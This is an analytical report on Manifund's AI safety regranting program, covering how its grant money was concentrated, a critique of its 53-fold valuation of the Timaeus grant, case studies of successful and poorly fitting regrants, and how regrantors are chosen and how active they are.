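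The smallest grants are the ones other funders would be least likely to make. Someone got $502 to travel from China to the conference ControlConf, and a student got $900 to present a paper at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. An urgent request for help presenting a poster in Tokyo received $600. Eight grants of this kind totaled about $10,500. Longview Philanthropy, a large funder in the field, rarely considers anything under $200,000, and for most foundations the paperwork for a $500 grant would cost more than the grant.

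About $60,000, a small part of the money, went to projects that, judging by their titles, had little to do with AI. These included $20,000 for a YouTube channel about progress, $8,000 for videos on free speech in Britain and $400 for a campaign against killing male chicks. The rules allow this, but a donor who responds to an appeal for AI safety regranting might not expect it.

### Local, small and fast

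Regrantors often gave to the same projects, so funding was more concentrated than the size of individual grants suggests. The eight best-funded projects received $1.11 million, 56% of the money. The other 80 averaged about $11,000 each.

| Project | What it does | Total | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | New AI safety research group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
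| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong, a conference venue and other projects | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | AI safety research and training | $115,000 | 4 |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | Feature film about people slowly losing control to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest | Explainers and demonstrations of AI | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research | Work on how AI systems might reason about agents they can't contact | $80,000 | 3 |
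| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | Support for new writers on AI | $70,000 | 2 |

Manifund says that good regrants are often "local, small & fast." A local grant comes through the regrantor's own network, before large funders know about the opportunity. "Small" describes the recipient. Manifund expects an organization that has raised $1 million to have a track record and a fundraising team, and to be known to Open Philanthropy already. A fast grant meets a need that can't wait. Manifund thinks organizations' yearly budgets are better left to larger funders, which are slower but have far more money.

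Forethought is a poor fit. It was an established research group, and Perez and Neel Nanda, who together gave $300,000 of the $365,000, both praised work they already knew well. Nanda had asked it to apply, so the grant was at least proactive. Alexandra Bates, who gave $50,000, wrote that Forethought seemed "at least somewhat funding constrained." That is a reasonable ground for a donation, but it applies to most nonprofits and doesn't explain why Forethought needed regrantors.

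The case for Lightcone is better, even though it was just as well known. Three of its four regrantors wrote about its trouble raising money from the usual funders or thought it worth supporting despite their own plans. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it, so regrantors were paying for something the largest funder would not have covered. Manifund allows for such cases, noting that Open Philanthropy sometimes sees a good opportunity but can't take it because of the risk to its reputation.

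Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to use his regranting budget for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. He wrote that Lightcone was outside that category, but that he was giving it $25,000, about half of what he had left. A regrantor who hasn't found enough unknown researchers can give the remainder to a respected organization. Such a grant may be good, but the donor could have made it without a regrantor.

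Some of the other large projects were closer to the program's aim. Lyptus was new, far from the field's main centers and in need of money to keep going. Becker relied on what colleagues knew about its founder. Nanda gave the Asterisk fellowship $60,000 because he thought existing funders had overlooked it. Forethought and Lightcone together received a quarter of the cycle's money. If donors want the program to concentrate on projects like Lyptus, Manifund could limit how much of a pot can go to organizations that have already raised $1 million.

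### When several regrantors back one project

A regrantor can make a grant alone, but in the 2025 cycle, 25 of the 88 projects were backed by at least two regrantors. Those 25 projects received about $1.28 million, or 64% of the money.

The regrantors who funded the same project did not choose independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three committee members who score a proposal separately. The dashboard lists grants from newest to oldest, and by that order Nanda's $200,000 for Forethought came first. The other four regrantors gave later that month, when they could see his grant. Richard Ngo's $100,000 similarly came before the other grants to Apart. The record doesn't show whether the later regrantors looked carefully or trusted someone they respect.

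Chen's grants also raise the count from 16 to 25. He was one of the regrantors on 15 of the 25 projects, often giving a few thousand dollars to get a proposal started. An early contribution from Manifund's founder can help draw attention to a stranger's proposal, but it is weaker evidence that regrantors with different knowledge agree.

Public donors contributed much less than regrantors. Regrantors gave all the money that five of the eight largest projects raised on Manifund, and all but about $1,000 of what AI Digest raised there. Other donors gave Apart about $20,000 and Lightcone roughly $100,000.

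### What the dashboard leaves out

The dashboard lists grants that went ahead but not proposals that regrantors turned down, and nobody records the conversations in which a regrantor told a friend no. Without these records, nobody can calculate an acceptance rate for regranting or easily tell how selective regrantors are. For comparison, grantmaking.ai, an open call run under Manifund with three of its regrantors as the first reviewers, reported funding 33 of 581 applications.

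The dashboard also omits self-funded regrants. Zhang's fund put $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, almost as much as all the regrantors in the 2025 cycle combined, but neither Zhang nor Gao is listed among that cycle's regrantors. If self-funding grows as Manifund hopes, the dashboard will cover a shrinking share of the grants individuals make on the site.

For the eight largest projects, the dashboard shows no written reason for six of the 25 regrantors' contributions. Most of the six were for $10,000 or less, but one was Lauren Mangla's $30,000 for the acausal research. An explanation would have been particularly helpful there because the subject is so unusual.

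The dashboard also omits the projects' outcomes. Manifund admitted in its 2023 review that grantees and regrantors had little contact after the grants were paid, so many projects may have had no report to publish.

Manifund's public record doesn't include grants that must stay confidential, because Manifund sends them to other funders. It suggested the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Open Philanthropy, though the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and a new Transformative AI Fund replaced it. Someone investigating a powerful company, or studying a weakness that others could exploit, may therefore be unable to use the fastest route to funding.

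Publicity can put off people with ordinary projects as well. When Manifund launched the program, Chen wrote that in an ideal world almost no information should be private, but gave about a 30% chance that Manifund would change its approach within a year. A commenter then pointed out that a public application is riskier for someone with a rare name than for a John Smith, because a search for the rare name will easily find the application.

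## Manifund grants followed to their outcomes

Manifund's oldest regrants are more than three years old, long enough to see what became of some recipients. Manifund is proudest of a 2023 grant to a few researchers who had a six-month plan and no funding. In 2026 their organization, Timaeus, merged into a new nonprofit, Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that the value of this one regrant exceeds the cost of all the others.

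### Timaeus

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks work, usually by analyzing a trained model. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed studying how a network's structure forms during training instead. They expected the important parts to appear in phase transitions, fairly sudden changes comparable to water freezing. They hoped to detect these transitions with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.

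They asked on Manifund for money to find out within six months whether the idea was worth pursuing. They planned to look for phase transitions in small models that other researchers had already reverse-engineered, and to assess, in confidence, whether the work might help companies build more capable AI. They had no other funding yet but had applied to Lightspeed Grants and SFF.

Evan Hubinger was the project's main funder. He had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of its leaders, through the training program MATS, so he knew far more about Hoogland than he could have learned from an application form. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson called this "the sweet spot for regranting." Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and was reviewing six past regrants in spring 2025.

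Rachel Weinberg, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch brought the total to $143,200. According to Manifund, Weinberg and Kidd added money on the strength of Hubinger's endorsement, so the four contributions reflected something closer to one expert's judgment than four independent ones. Austin Chen remembers regrantors playing "chicken" over Timaeus, with everyone thinking it was obviously good but nobody sure whose budget should pay for it.

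A year later, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* listed the team's results. With collaborators, the team had developed a way to estimate how far a model's parameters can change before its behavior changes meaningfully, and had used it on models with hundreds of millions of parameters. The researchers found phase transitions in very simple models. Larger models also developed in stages, but without the same sharp transitions. Richardson wrote that the work seemed to have validated the idea of phase transitions. That is a little generous, but learning where the idea holds is a good result for a six-month test.

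Outside opinion of the research is favorable but limited. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment theory, reviewed the original post by Hoogland and colleagues and called the agenda one of the most interesting in existence. Adam Gleave, a regrantor who advised Timaeus informally, praised the team's execution in 2024. But he had not studied the research in depth, and he was skeptical of this type of theory because similar theories had explained less than people hoped.

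SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 in late 2023, and Coefficient Giving followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 the Timaeus team joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to start Resolution, which aims to use AI to speed up theoretical work on alignment. A month later Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's founders say the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet."

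Manifund says much less about its second grant to Timaeus. In 2024 the team asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680 through the site. In a closing report posted in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work stopped, Hoogland wrote that the team had never started one project and had not built the detector for hidden backdoors that it had planned in another. The team did not publish the third project, though some of the ideas went into a paper that the AI Security Institute funded. The fourth led to a position paper and further research. These results are reasonable for about an eighth of the requested money, but too modest to help with fundraising.

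### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values Timaeus as if it had been a startup. Investors who buy a tenth of a company for $1 million value the whole company at $10 million, and a later round at a higher price shows how much their shares have gained. A charity has no shares, so Manifund imagines some and assumes that each year's donors buy the same fraction of the charity. Whatever that fraction is, the charity's implied value then grows in proportion to the amount it raises each year.

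1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, which Manifund counts as a single round.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,200 has therefore grown to about $7.6 million, compared with $5.2 million for the whole regranting budget to date.

The 20% is cautious, since four of the seven founders Resolution named at launch came from Timaeus. Other parts of the calculation are more generous. Only $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Counting just the guaranteed money, the stake is worth about $5.2 million, so the grant only breaks even with the program.

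Manifund also leaves out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a startup whenever it issues new shares. If donors bought 20% of Timaeus every year, those from 2023 would have kept about half (80% × 80% × 80%) of their original share after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, and their stake would be worth $3.9 million. The stake would be worth more than the whole program only if each year's donors bought less than about 12%.

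A deeper problem is that a grant doesn't measure value the way a share price does. Shareholders own something they could sell, whereas the $160 million is a budget for salaries and computing, and nobody knows yet what the work will achieve. By Manifund's method, a charity that learned to do the same research for half the money would look half as successful. Funders' budgets have also grown enormously, so a successful group from 2023 could attract far larger grants without having improved in proportion.

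However accurately Timaeus is valued, the regrantors' share of the credit depends on how likely it was to succeed without them. In 2025 Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have obtained its later funding anyway, but Manifund's calculation a year later does not account for that possibility. If the chance was 90%, the regrantors deserve credit for a tenth of the $7.6 million, or $0.76 million, plus the value of the earlier start. Claiming the full $5.2 million would require at least a 68% chance that Timaeus would have failed without its regrantors, which conflicts with Richardson's view.

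| Change to Manifund's assumptions | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Count only the guaranteed $108 million | $5.2 million |
| Donors buy 20% of the charity each year | $3.9 million |
| 90% chance of the same funding anyway | $0.76 million |
| All three changes | $0.26 million |

Even the lowest figure is nearly twice what the regrantors gave, so the grant looks good under any of these assumptions. But most of them don't support the claim that it paid for the whole program.

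The 90% chance of funding anyway is a guess, with evidence on both sides. Timaeus had already applied to SFF, which gave it three times as much as the regrantors within a few months, but SFF's evaluators could read the regrantors' public comments before deciding. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that this early backing played a significant role in the later grants. As a grateful recipient, Hoogland is not the best judge of this, but the backing could plausibly have helped, and a well-known researcher's endorsement would matter most for an unfamiliar mathematical idea. If the chance of funding anyway was 70%, the regrantors' credit rises to $2.3 million.

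The value of the earlier start is easier to estimate roughly. Hoogland says the regrant let the team begin months sooner, and since SFF's money arrived in the fall, three months is a fair guess. Timaeus reported raising $800,000 to cover October 2023 through the end of 2024, or about $53,000 a month. If its work was worth what donors paid for it, three extra months were worth about $160,000, slightly more than the regrant.

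The early start would be worth far more if it had also brought Resolution forward by three months, but this seems unlikely. Resolution's founders attribute their timing to recent improvements in AI systems that can write code and do mathematics, and those improvements would have come at the same time regardless of when Timaeus began.

A commenter on Manifund's post suggested a simpler way to reward early donors, in which any large funder that later backs a project would repay them. Direct grantors on Lightcone Commons get similar refunds. The regrantors would have got back $143,200 to spend on the next unknown project, without anyone having to put a value on Timaeus. Regrantors would then have a reason to fund a promising project even if they expected a larger funder to pay eventually.

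### Five more successes

Manifund's 2026 list of its best regrants has five other entries, but the regrantor was both early and likely to have made the difference in only some of them.

| Grantee | Regrants | First outside money? | Would the grantee have asked anyway? | Would someone else have paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Long | $7,200 | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps, but the money was not essential |
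| ChinaTalk | About $38,000 | Yes | Yes | Probably not soon |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | No, others had given $2 million | Yes | Others already had |

Robert Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Joel Becker shared a house with him for a couple of months in early 2023 and heard him wonder whether to ask AI companies for access to their models. Long had decided not to bother them. Becker thought this was preposterous for a leading expert and began encouraging him to be more ambitious. That October, Long's proposal, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, requested five weeks' salary. Becker estimated that interviews and job applications would otherwise take 100 hours of those weeks, rounded this up to 120, and paid $60 an hour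 to free the time for research.

Becker disclosed the house share and wrote that Long did not, "in some sense," need funding. The encouragement probably mattered more than the $7,200. Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" and reported finishing a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' statements about themselves could be evidence of their moral status. He had started the paper before the grant, so Becker at most helped him finish it.

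A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the possible welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. It is hard to credit five weeks of research with the creation of a new organization. But if Becker's grant made Eleos even one percentage point more likely to exist, it accounts for $20,000 of the money Eleos raised, nearly three times the size of the grant. Very small grants to well-placed people can be worthwhile even if their effects are too small to detect, but this also makes it easy to defend a small grant that had no effect.

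ChinaTalk is the clearest case of a regrantor filling a funding gap. When Jordan Schneider asked for support in 2023, he was running the newsletter and podcast part-time on $35,000 a year with no outside funding. According to the comments on ChinaTalk's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, Becker already listened to the podcast and wanted to know why no funder had supported something this good. After a call with Schneider, Becker concluded that grantmakers knew little about China and were nervous about the politics, and that Schneider had only just started asking for funding. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, reportedly admired ChinaTalk but was too busy to consider grants of this size.

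Becker worried after the call that the opportunity was too good to be true, checked with a China expert and a senior researcher, and then offered $10,000. Becker and Hubinger later gave more. The first outside funding let Schneider cut back on the consulting he was living on. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and several funders, including Coefficient Giving. It covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before Western investors panicked about it in January 2025.

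Richardson also points out that ChinaTalk's subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 after the first regrant. This is weak evidence of the regrant's effect, because the audience had grown by 140% in the year before the regrant and then took about a year and a half to double. The regrants came to only a quarter of the $150,000 Schneider wanted for his main project, which included a full-time researcher on China and AI. They seem to have kept a good publication going until larger funders noticed it.

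Neuronpedia began as a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Its creator, Johnny Lin, posted the proposal on Manifund and calls the people there "our first donors." They gave $2,500, but Lin received about $25,000 elsewhere in the same period, so the project would almost certainly have continued without Manifund. Lin later dropped the game that the donors had funded and turned the site into a research tool that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

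The $25,000 that regrantors gave Joseph Bloom in the same month probably did more. Bloom had been doing independent research for six months, and the money paid for another six. He used the grant to release a widely used software library, worked with Lin on Neuronpedia, and now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 in January 2024 so that a doctoral student and an undergraduate could hire consultants to write questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and other fields. The resulting WMDP benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions, became the standard test for unlearning, the attempt to remove such knowledge from a model. Nobody has explained publicly whether Hendrycks's own organization or another funder would have paid for the work without this grant.

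Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave it $335,000 in late 2023. Manifund admits that the earlier funding makes this grant less exciting. It still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo's commercial arm raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Investors buy shares, so that would imply a real valuation, unlike the one for Timaeus. But they are paying for expected profits, which may have little to do with how much safer Apollo makes AI.

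The list is missing one of Richardson's three favorites from 2025, Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research, which received $9,000 from Neel Nanda and Kidd. Manifund credits the publicity with getting Coefficient Giving to fund the rest, but by Richardson's figures Coefficient Giving gave only $5,000, while other donors on the site gave $12,000. The survey came out but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's. Leech did not produce the polished version for policymakers, and the extra money went toward the next edition. Nanda was less enthusiastic about the grant afterwards than Richardson was.

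### Three poor fits

Richardson also chose three regrants that seemed wrong for the program. Chen added that he did not think they were bad grants, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. He objected that they resembled late investments in companies that everyone already knew were good.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark. The details were confidential, so other funders could learn little from the grant. Epoch already had substantial support from Open Philanthropy and SFF, but Aschenbrenner said none of it was for this project. Richardson wondered whether Epoch and its funders therefore considered the benchmark less valuable than Epoch's other work. That is possible, but large funders can also be slow to pay for pilots.

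Richardson's worry about harm is harder to dismiss. AI companies can use a good benchmark to train better models, and OpenAI had commissioned and had access to most of Epoch's earlier mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Readers did not know what the new benchmark measured or who would own it, so they could not tell whether it raised the same concern. They had to trust Aschenbrenner, and no other regrantor had funded the project.

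The largest of the three grants was $250,000 from Hendrycks to AI Frontiers, a publication for essays on AI. The Center for AI Safety created it, and Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the publication but saw little reason to fund it through a regrantor. Donors can already give to the center directly, and those who give Hendrycks a budget presumably want him to find good work elsewhere.

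Hendrycks disputed the choice of example. He said that AI Frontiers was two weeks old and that the WMDP grant would have been a fairer case because it was similar and had had more time to show results. A year later, WMDP was on Manifund's list of successes. This supports Hendrycks's view that a regrantor's involvement doesn't make a project bad. But Richardson had argued that a donor could have funded AI Frontiers without a regranting program, not that it would fail, so WMDP's success doesn't counter that objection.

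Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson feared that its leaders were too inexperienced to grow so quickly, a concern that both Gleave and SaferAI had also raised. If so, more money would help SaferAI less than it would help a group that lacked only money. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have made any progress in the EU, and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, which left it with few other sources. That lack of alternatives makes SaferAI the best fit of the three. Richardson's doubts about its management may have been correct, but they would apply equally to a grant from a foundation.

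Chen noticed that the grants tended to be for $100,000 or more, go to established organizations with plenty of money, and come from a single, extremely busy regrantor. He cautioned that most regrants have only one regrantor, that a single large bet is sometimes right, and that busy people are often busy because they are good at their jobs. Famous regrantors also help Manifund raise money, which is a reason to appoint them but doesn't suggest that their grants will be better.

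Two of Manifund's later successes had these warning signs, which suggests the signs predict little about a grant's outcome. The WMDP grant was large and came from one busy regrantor. Apollo received even more and was already well funded. The signs are more useful for identifying grants that a foundation could have made just as easily, which is mainly what Chen meant them for.

### The other 190 projects

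These two reviews discuss 11 of the 201 projects that Manifund's regrantors have funded, and about a quarter of the money they granted. Manifund picked the 2026 list with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranked past regrants in hindsight. Manifund used the top five and the eighth. Any such ranking favors organizations that have become well known, and doesn't measure how often regrantors backed people who achieved little.

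Neither review describes a grant that failed outright. Richardson criticized the three poor fits for how the money reached them, and one of those projects was only two weeks old. A program that takes risks on unknown people must have had failures by now, and donors would learn more from reading about a few of them than about another success.

Manifund argues in its defense that giving is "hits-based," meaning that a few grants produce most of the good, so a few successes can show that the program works. The premise is reasonable, but the successes need to be compared with the outcomes of proposals that regrantors passed over, some of which may also have done well. If those proposals succeeded as often as the funded ones, the regrantors would have shown no skill in choosing, and their money would have made little difference.

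A better study could briefly check all 201 projects, then investigate every apparent success and a random selection of the rest. Investigating all of them at three hours each would take one person about 15 weeks. Investigating only a random sample would take less time but could easily miss the grants that matter most. If 2% of projects produced most of the value, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

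The study should also follow proposals from the same period that regrantors considered and turned down. People outside Manifund would judge the results, ideally without knowing which projects had received regrants. They would record when each project first got money from another funder and ask other likely funders whether they would have supported it. Some of these funders' answers would be unreliable after three years, but asking them would still be better than asking only the grantees.

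Manifund could collect stronger evidence from its next regrantors. When making a grant, each could estimate and record the chance that the project would find the money elsewhere within six months. When a regrantor couldn't decide between two projects and could afford only one, they could toss a coin, and Manifund could track both projects. The share of losing projects that soon found other funding would give a rough estimate of how often regrantors had merely paid before another funder would have. A few dozen pairs would be too few to measure the chance of another Timaeus, but enough to replace the guess of 90% with a measured rate for grants of this kind.

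## How regrantors are chosen and how they perform

Manifund thinks the most important choice it and its donors make is who gets the budgets. The criteria have changed a good deal since 2022.

### Three sets of criteria

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2025 | Manifund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Ideas the fund would miss | Judgment, and wider coverage of the field | At least one of "taste, dealflow, and hustle" |
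| Time | Proactive people, no set hours | About five hours a month | The same, but very busy people can qualify |
| People with other access to money | Leaned against them | Mostly no | Yes, including professional grantmakers |
| Beginners | Yes, as a way to learn | Only with a track record | Some, with small pots |

The FTX Future Fund warned that its regrantors would not be a "who's who" of effective altruism and that many of the people its staff most admired would get no budget. It invited the first 21 regrantors, then let anyone apply or nominate someone else. Because it chose people who were new to grantmaking, the fund had little evidence of how they would handle six- or seven-figure budgets, so it relied on screening their grants.

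In 2025 Manifund wanted regrantors who had been "early and right" about a project or a person. It preferred managers to researchers because managers come across more leads in their ordinary work. It also wanted regrantors in different cities, research areas and rival AI companies. It mostly avoided people who already made grants or could easily get a philanthropist to listen, because they could probably get their best ideas funded anyway. These criteria are sensible, but few people meet all of them, because someone with a record of spotting good projects early is likely to be busy and to have donors asking for advice.

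The 2025 criteria also left less room for beginners. In 2023 Manifund had given about $50,000 each to 11 people, some of them little known. One was Joel Becker, who became one of its most active regrantors and later joined METR, an organization that tests AI systems. When every budget is at least $100,000 and goes to an established expert, the program has no cheap way to find people like him. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* brings back small budgets and lists training new regrantors among the program's benefits.

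For 2026, Manifund asks prospective regrantors for at least one of taste, dealflow and hustle, and preferably more. Dealflow, a term from venture capital, is the stream of fundable projects that reaches someone, and hustle is roughly the energy to look for more and follow up. Accepting people with only one of these is risky because a good grant usually needs all three. Someone with excellent taste will still make few grants if they never hear of new projects, and plenty of leads will result in bad grants if the regrantor has poor taste.

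Manifund now welcomes professional grantmakers, reasoning that they come across projects too small, odd or off-topic for their employers. That is a good reason to give them a budget for such projects. But if they fund something their foundation would have paid for, the donor only saves the foundation money. The change is limited in practice, since only one of the 34 people on Manifund's wish list is listed as a current foundation grantmaker: Oscar Delaney, who works on AI policy at the funder Macroscopic. Only one person on the list, Oliver Habryka, is also among the first seven evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

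Employees of AI companies know the research better than almost anyone, but those who can fund part of their own regranting budgets have less need of a donor. Investors are practiced at judging founders, but they mostly hear about companies and seldom about the travel grants and short research projects that regranting handles well. Both groups are also short of time. In Richardson's 2025 review, Austin Chen listed being extremely busy among the signs that a regrantor may be a poor fit. Manifund now thinks a busy person can do well if their day job brings them grant opportunities.

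### Who makes grants

Beckstead and colleagues reported that by mid-June 2022, more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets. If there were 100 regrantors and half were active, those 50 had averaged between three and four grants each. The full program was only about ten weeks old, so a slow start was natural. A regrantor who considers projects and rejects them all has also done the job properly, but the fund's figures don't distinguish these regrantors from those who never looked.

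Manifund's record covers a longer period and lists regrantors by name. This table is calculated from the rounded amounts on Manifund's dashboard for April 2025 to June 2026. It leaves out Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman, who gave $100 each.

| Regrantor | Among the first ten announced for 2025? | Grants | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Yes | 22 | $450,000 | $200,000 |
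| Joel Becker | Yes | 11 | $351,000 | $100,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | No | 38 | $215,000 | $20,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Yes | 9 | $168,000 | $85,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Yes | 3 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Ethan Perez | No | 2 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | No | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | Yes | 5 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Yes | 4 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | No | 7 | $95,000 | $24,000 |
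| Austin Chen | No | 30 | $92,000 | $10,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Yes | 10 | $83,000 | $25,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | Yes | 0 | $0 | None |
| Aidan O'Gara | Yes | 0 | $0 | None |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Yes | 0 | $0 | None |

Regrantors used their budgets very differently. Nanda and Becker gave 40% of the money, while Kidd and Chen gave 15% of it but made nearly half of the grants. Kidd's 38 grants averaged less than $6,000. Perez and Bates made two grants each, all four to organizations that other regrantors also funded.

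Kidd also made grants the most steadily, with at least one in 14 of the 15 months. Kidd runs MATS, which takes in a new group every few months, so new people who need small amounts of money keep turning up. This supports Manifund's idea that a regrantor's job should supply leads for grants. Kidd's record also suggests that a busy chief executive can make many grants if each is small enough to decide on quickly.

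Manifund does not seem to have explained why Thiergart, O'Gara and Besiroglu made no grants. It announced budgets of at least $100,000 each, so three unused budgets would have left at least $300,000 unspent. That is unlikely, because the dashboard shows that regrantors spent about $2 million of the cycle's $2.1 million budget. Either the three never took up their budgets or Manifund later gave most of the money to others, perhaps to some of the five active regrantors who were not among the first ten. If so, the donors lost little, though applicants who counted on those three specialists would have been disappointed.

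O'Gara's case is the most relevant to 2026. He already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, but Manifund made an exception for him because a personal budget would let him make smaller grants and ones that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. Manifund has invited more professional grantmakers, although O'Gara made no grants from that budget and his case therefore doesn't show whether they use this freedom.

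A LessWrong user who had reviewed AI safety funders complained that many of Manifund's best regrantors seemed inactive and that some of its choices were very questionable. Chen agreed that regrantors were less active than he would like and said they had historically made many of their grants in the last months of the year. He defended the choices, writing that Manifund was less pessimistic about AI than the critic and less inclined to support a pause in its development, but that it had handled money for the campaign group PauseAI. He asked the critic to judge regrantors by their grants instead of their "vibe" and to suggest better ones.

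The critic named eight people, including Ngo, who was in Besiroglu's cohort, and asked for a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's $400,000 grant from 2023. Chen's standard is fair to Aschenbrenner, whose grants anyone can examine, but it doesn't help with Besiroglu, who had no grants to judge. Besiroglu works at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate most human work, and the critic thought those views alone made him a bad choice for a safety program. Before a person makes their first grant, a donor can judge them by little except their views and past work.

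The critic also objected that applicants could not know about the year-end rush. The rush had disappeared by the 2025 cycle, when regrantors gave about $400,000 from October to December 2025, or 20% of the cycle's money in 20% of its months. Monthly funding was still uneven, ranging from $42,000 in June 2026 to $372,000 in February, when nearly all of it went to Forethought. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on whether one or two people happen to be looking. The critic suspected that many proposals never reached anyone with a budget, and suggested asking regrantors to describe their interests so that software could send them suitable proposals.

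### What Becker learned from a first budget

In the second half of 2023, Becker committed about $51,000 to eight projects. Becker had run a selective fellowship and expected a large professional network to be the main advantage. Chen, a former participant in that fellowship, had agreed.

Looking back, Becker thought both of them had been wrong. Only one of the eight grants came from asking the network for recommendations, and the recommender had already funded that grantee. Another, to Robert Long, came from something Becker would have known without being a regrantor.

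Becker offered three explanations. Leads tend to come up in conversation, and 2023 had been an unusually solitary year. The budget was too small for the most ambitious suggestions, such as paying a talented person to start an organization. People asked for recommendations also tend to mention projects they have already heard of rather than think up new ones.

Becker's other habits worked better. Three of the eight grantees asked for money only because Becker encouraged them to. Becker looked for grantees other funders considered too small or politically awkward. Becker left technical proposals to regrantors who could judge them more easily, and those proposals all found funders with more expertise. This is one regrantor's account of their own work, but it is unusually specific. It suggests that Manifund should ask candidates which unfunded projects they have found recently, rather than how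 many people they know.

Having to choose in public also made Becker more careful. Wasting $100,000 a year mattered more than wasting $10,000, but Becker thought social pressure mattered most, especially the fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues. Becker had worried that holding a budget would change how people behaved, but saw little of this. A commenter on the Future Fund's June update had expected to turn down a public role for the same reason, since every new acquaintance might be after the money. Other commenters feared that a public list would bring regrantors too many requests. With a private list, however, strangers with good projects can't find the regrantor most likely to understand their work.

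#### Why early grants look good

Becker worried mainly that a regrantor's first grants would look better than later ones. A new regrantor starts with years of knowledge about who deserves funding. The first budget goes to the best of these people, and after that the regrantor can fund only new opportunities as they come up.

Suppose a regrantor knows of five good unfunded projects and hears of two more each year. They receive $50,000 and give $10,000 to each of the five, and all five do well. The program then doubles their budget to $100,000. In the second year the regrantor has only two good projects, which need $20,000 in total, and must either put the other $80,000 into weaker ones or leave it unspent. The regrantor's judgment is as good as before, but the first year's results depended on a stock of leads that has now been used up.

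This is a problem for any program that gives regrantors bigger budgets after a strong start. Becker worried much less about adding regrantors, since each new one brings a fresh stock.

Becker's later record is consistent with the worry but doesn't confirm it. In the 2025 cycle Becker spent about seven times as much as in 2023, on six projects instead of eight, and 63% of the money went to Lyptus Research and AI Digest. Becker may have run out of small leads. The larger budget may also have allowed the kind of grant that Becker's contacts had been suggesting in 2023, since Lyptus was a new organization that needed far more than $50,000. Becker had also taken the job at METR by then, and a new job can give a regrantor new leads.

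### Whether budgets follow results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund adjusts its Speculators' budgets with a formula based on later evaluators' opinions. At the Future Fund and Manifund, staff have decided which regrantors get more money.

All the refills that Beckstead and colleagues described came within months of a regrantor's first grants, so the Future Fund's staff were judging the regrantor's energy and choice of projects. Manifund did the same in August 2023, when it raised Evan Hubinger's and Abramovitch's budgets by $50,000 each, praising their grants and thanking them for contacting promising people and reviewing proposals. Raising their budgets looks good in hindsight, given what became of Timaeus and Joseph Bloom, but Manifund could not have known then how either grant would turn out.

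Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* argues that raising the budgets of high performers motivates regrantors, gives more authority to people who have done well, and turns their record into a number. Manifund later compared this to a prediction market, in which good forecasters gain money and therefore influence. But a prediction market pays out after an event has happened, when everyone can see who was right, while a staff member who raises a regrantor's budget after two months is making another forecast about how the grants will turn out.

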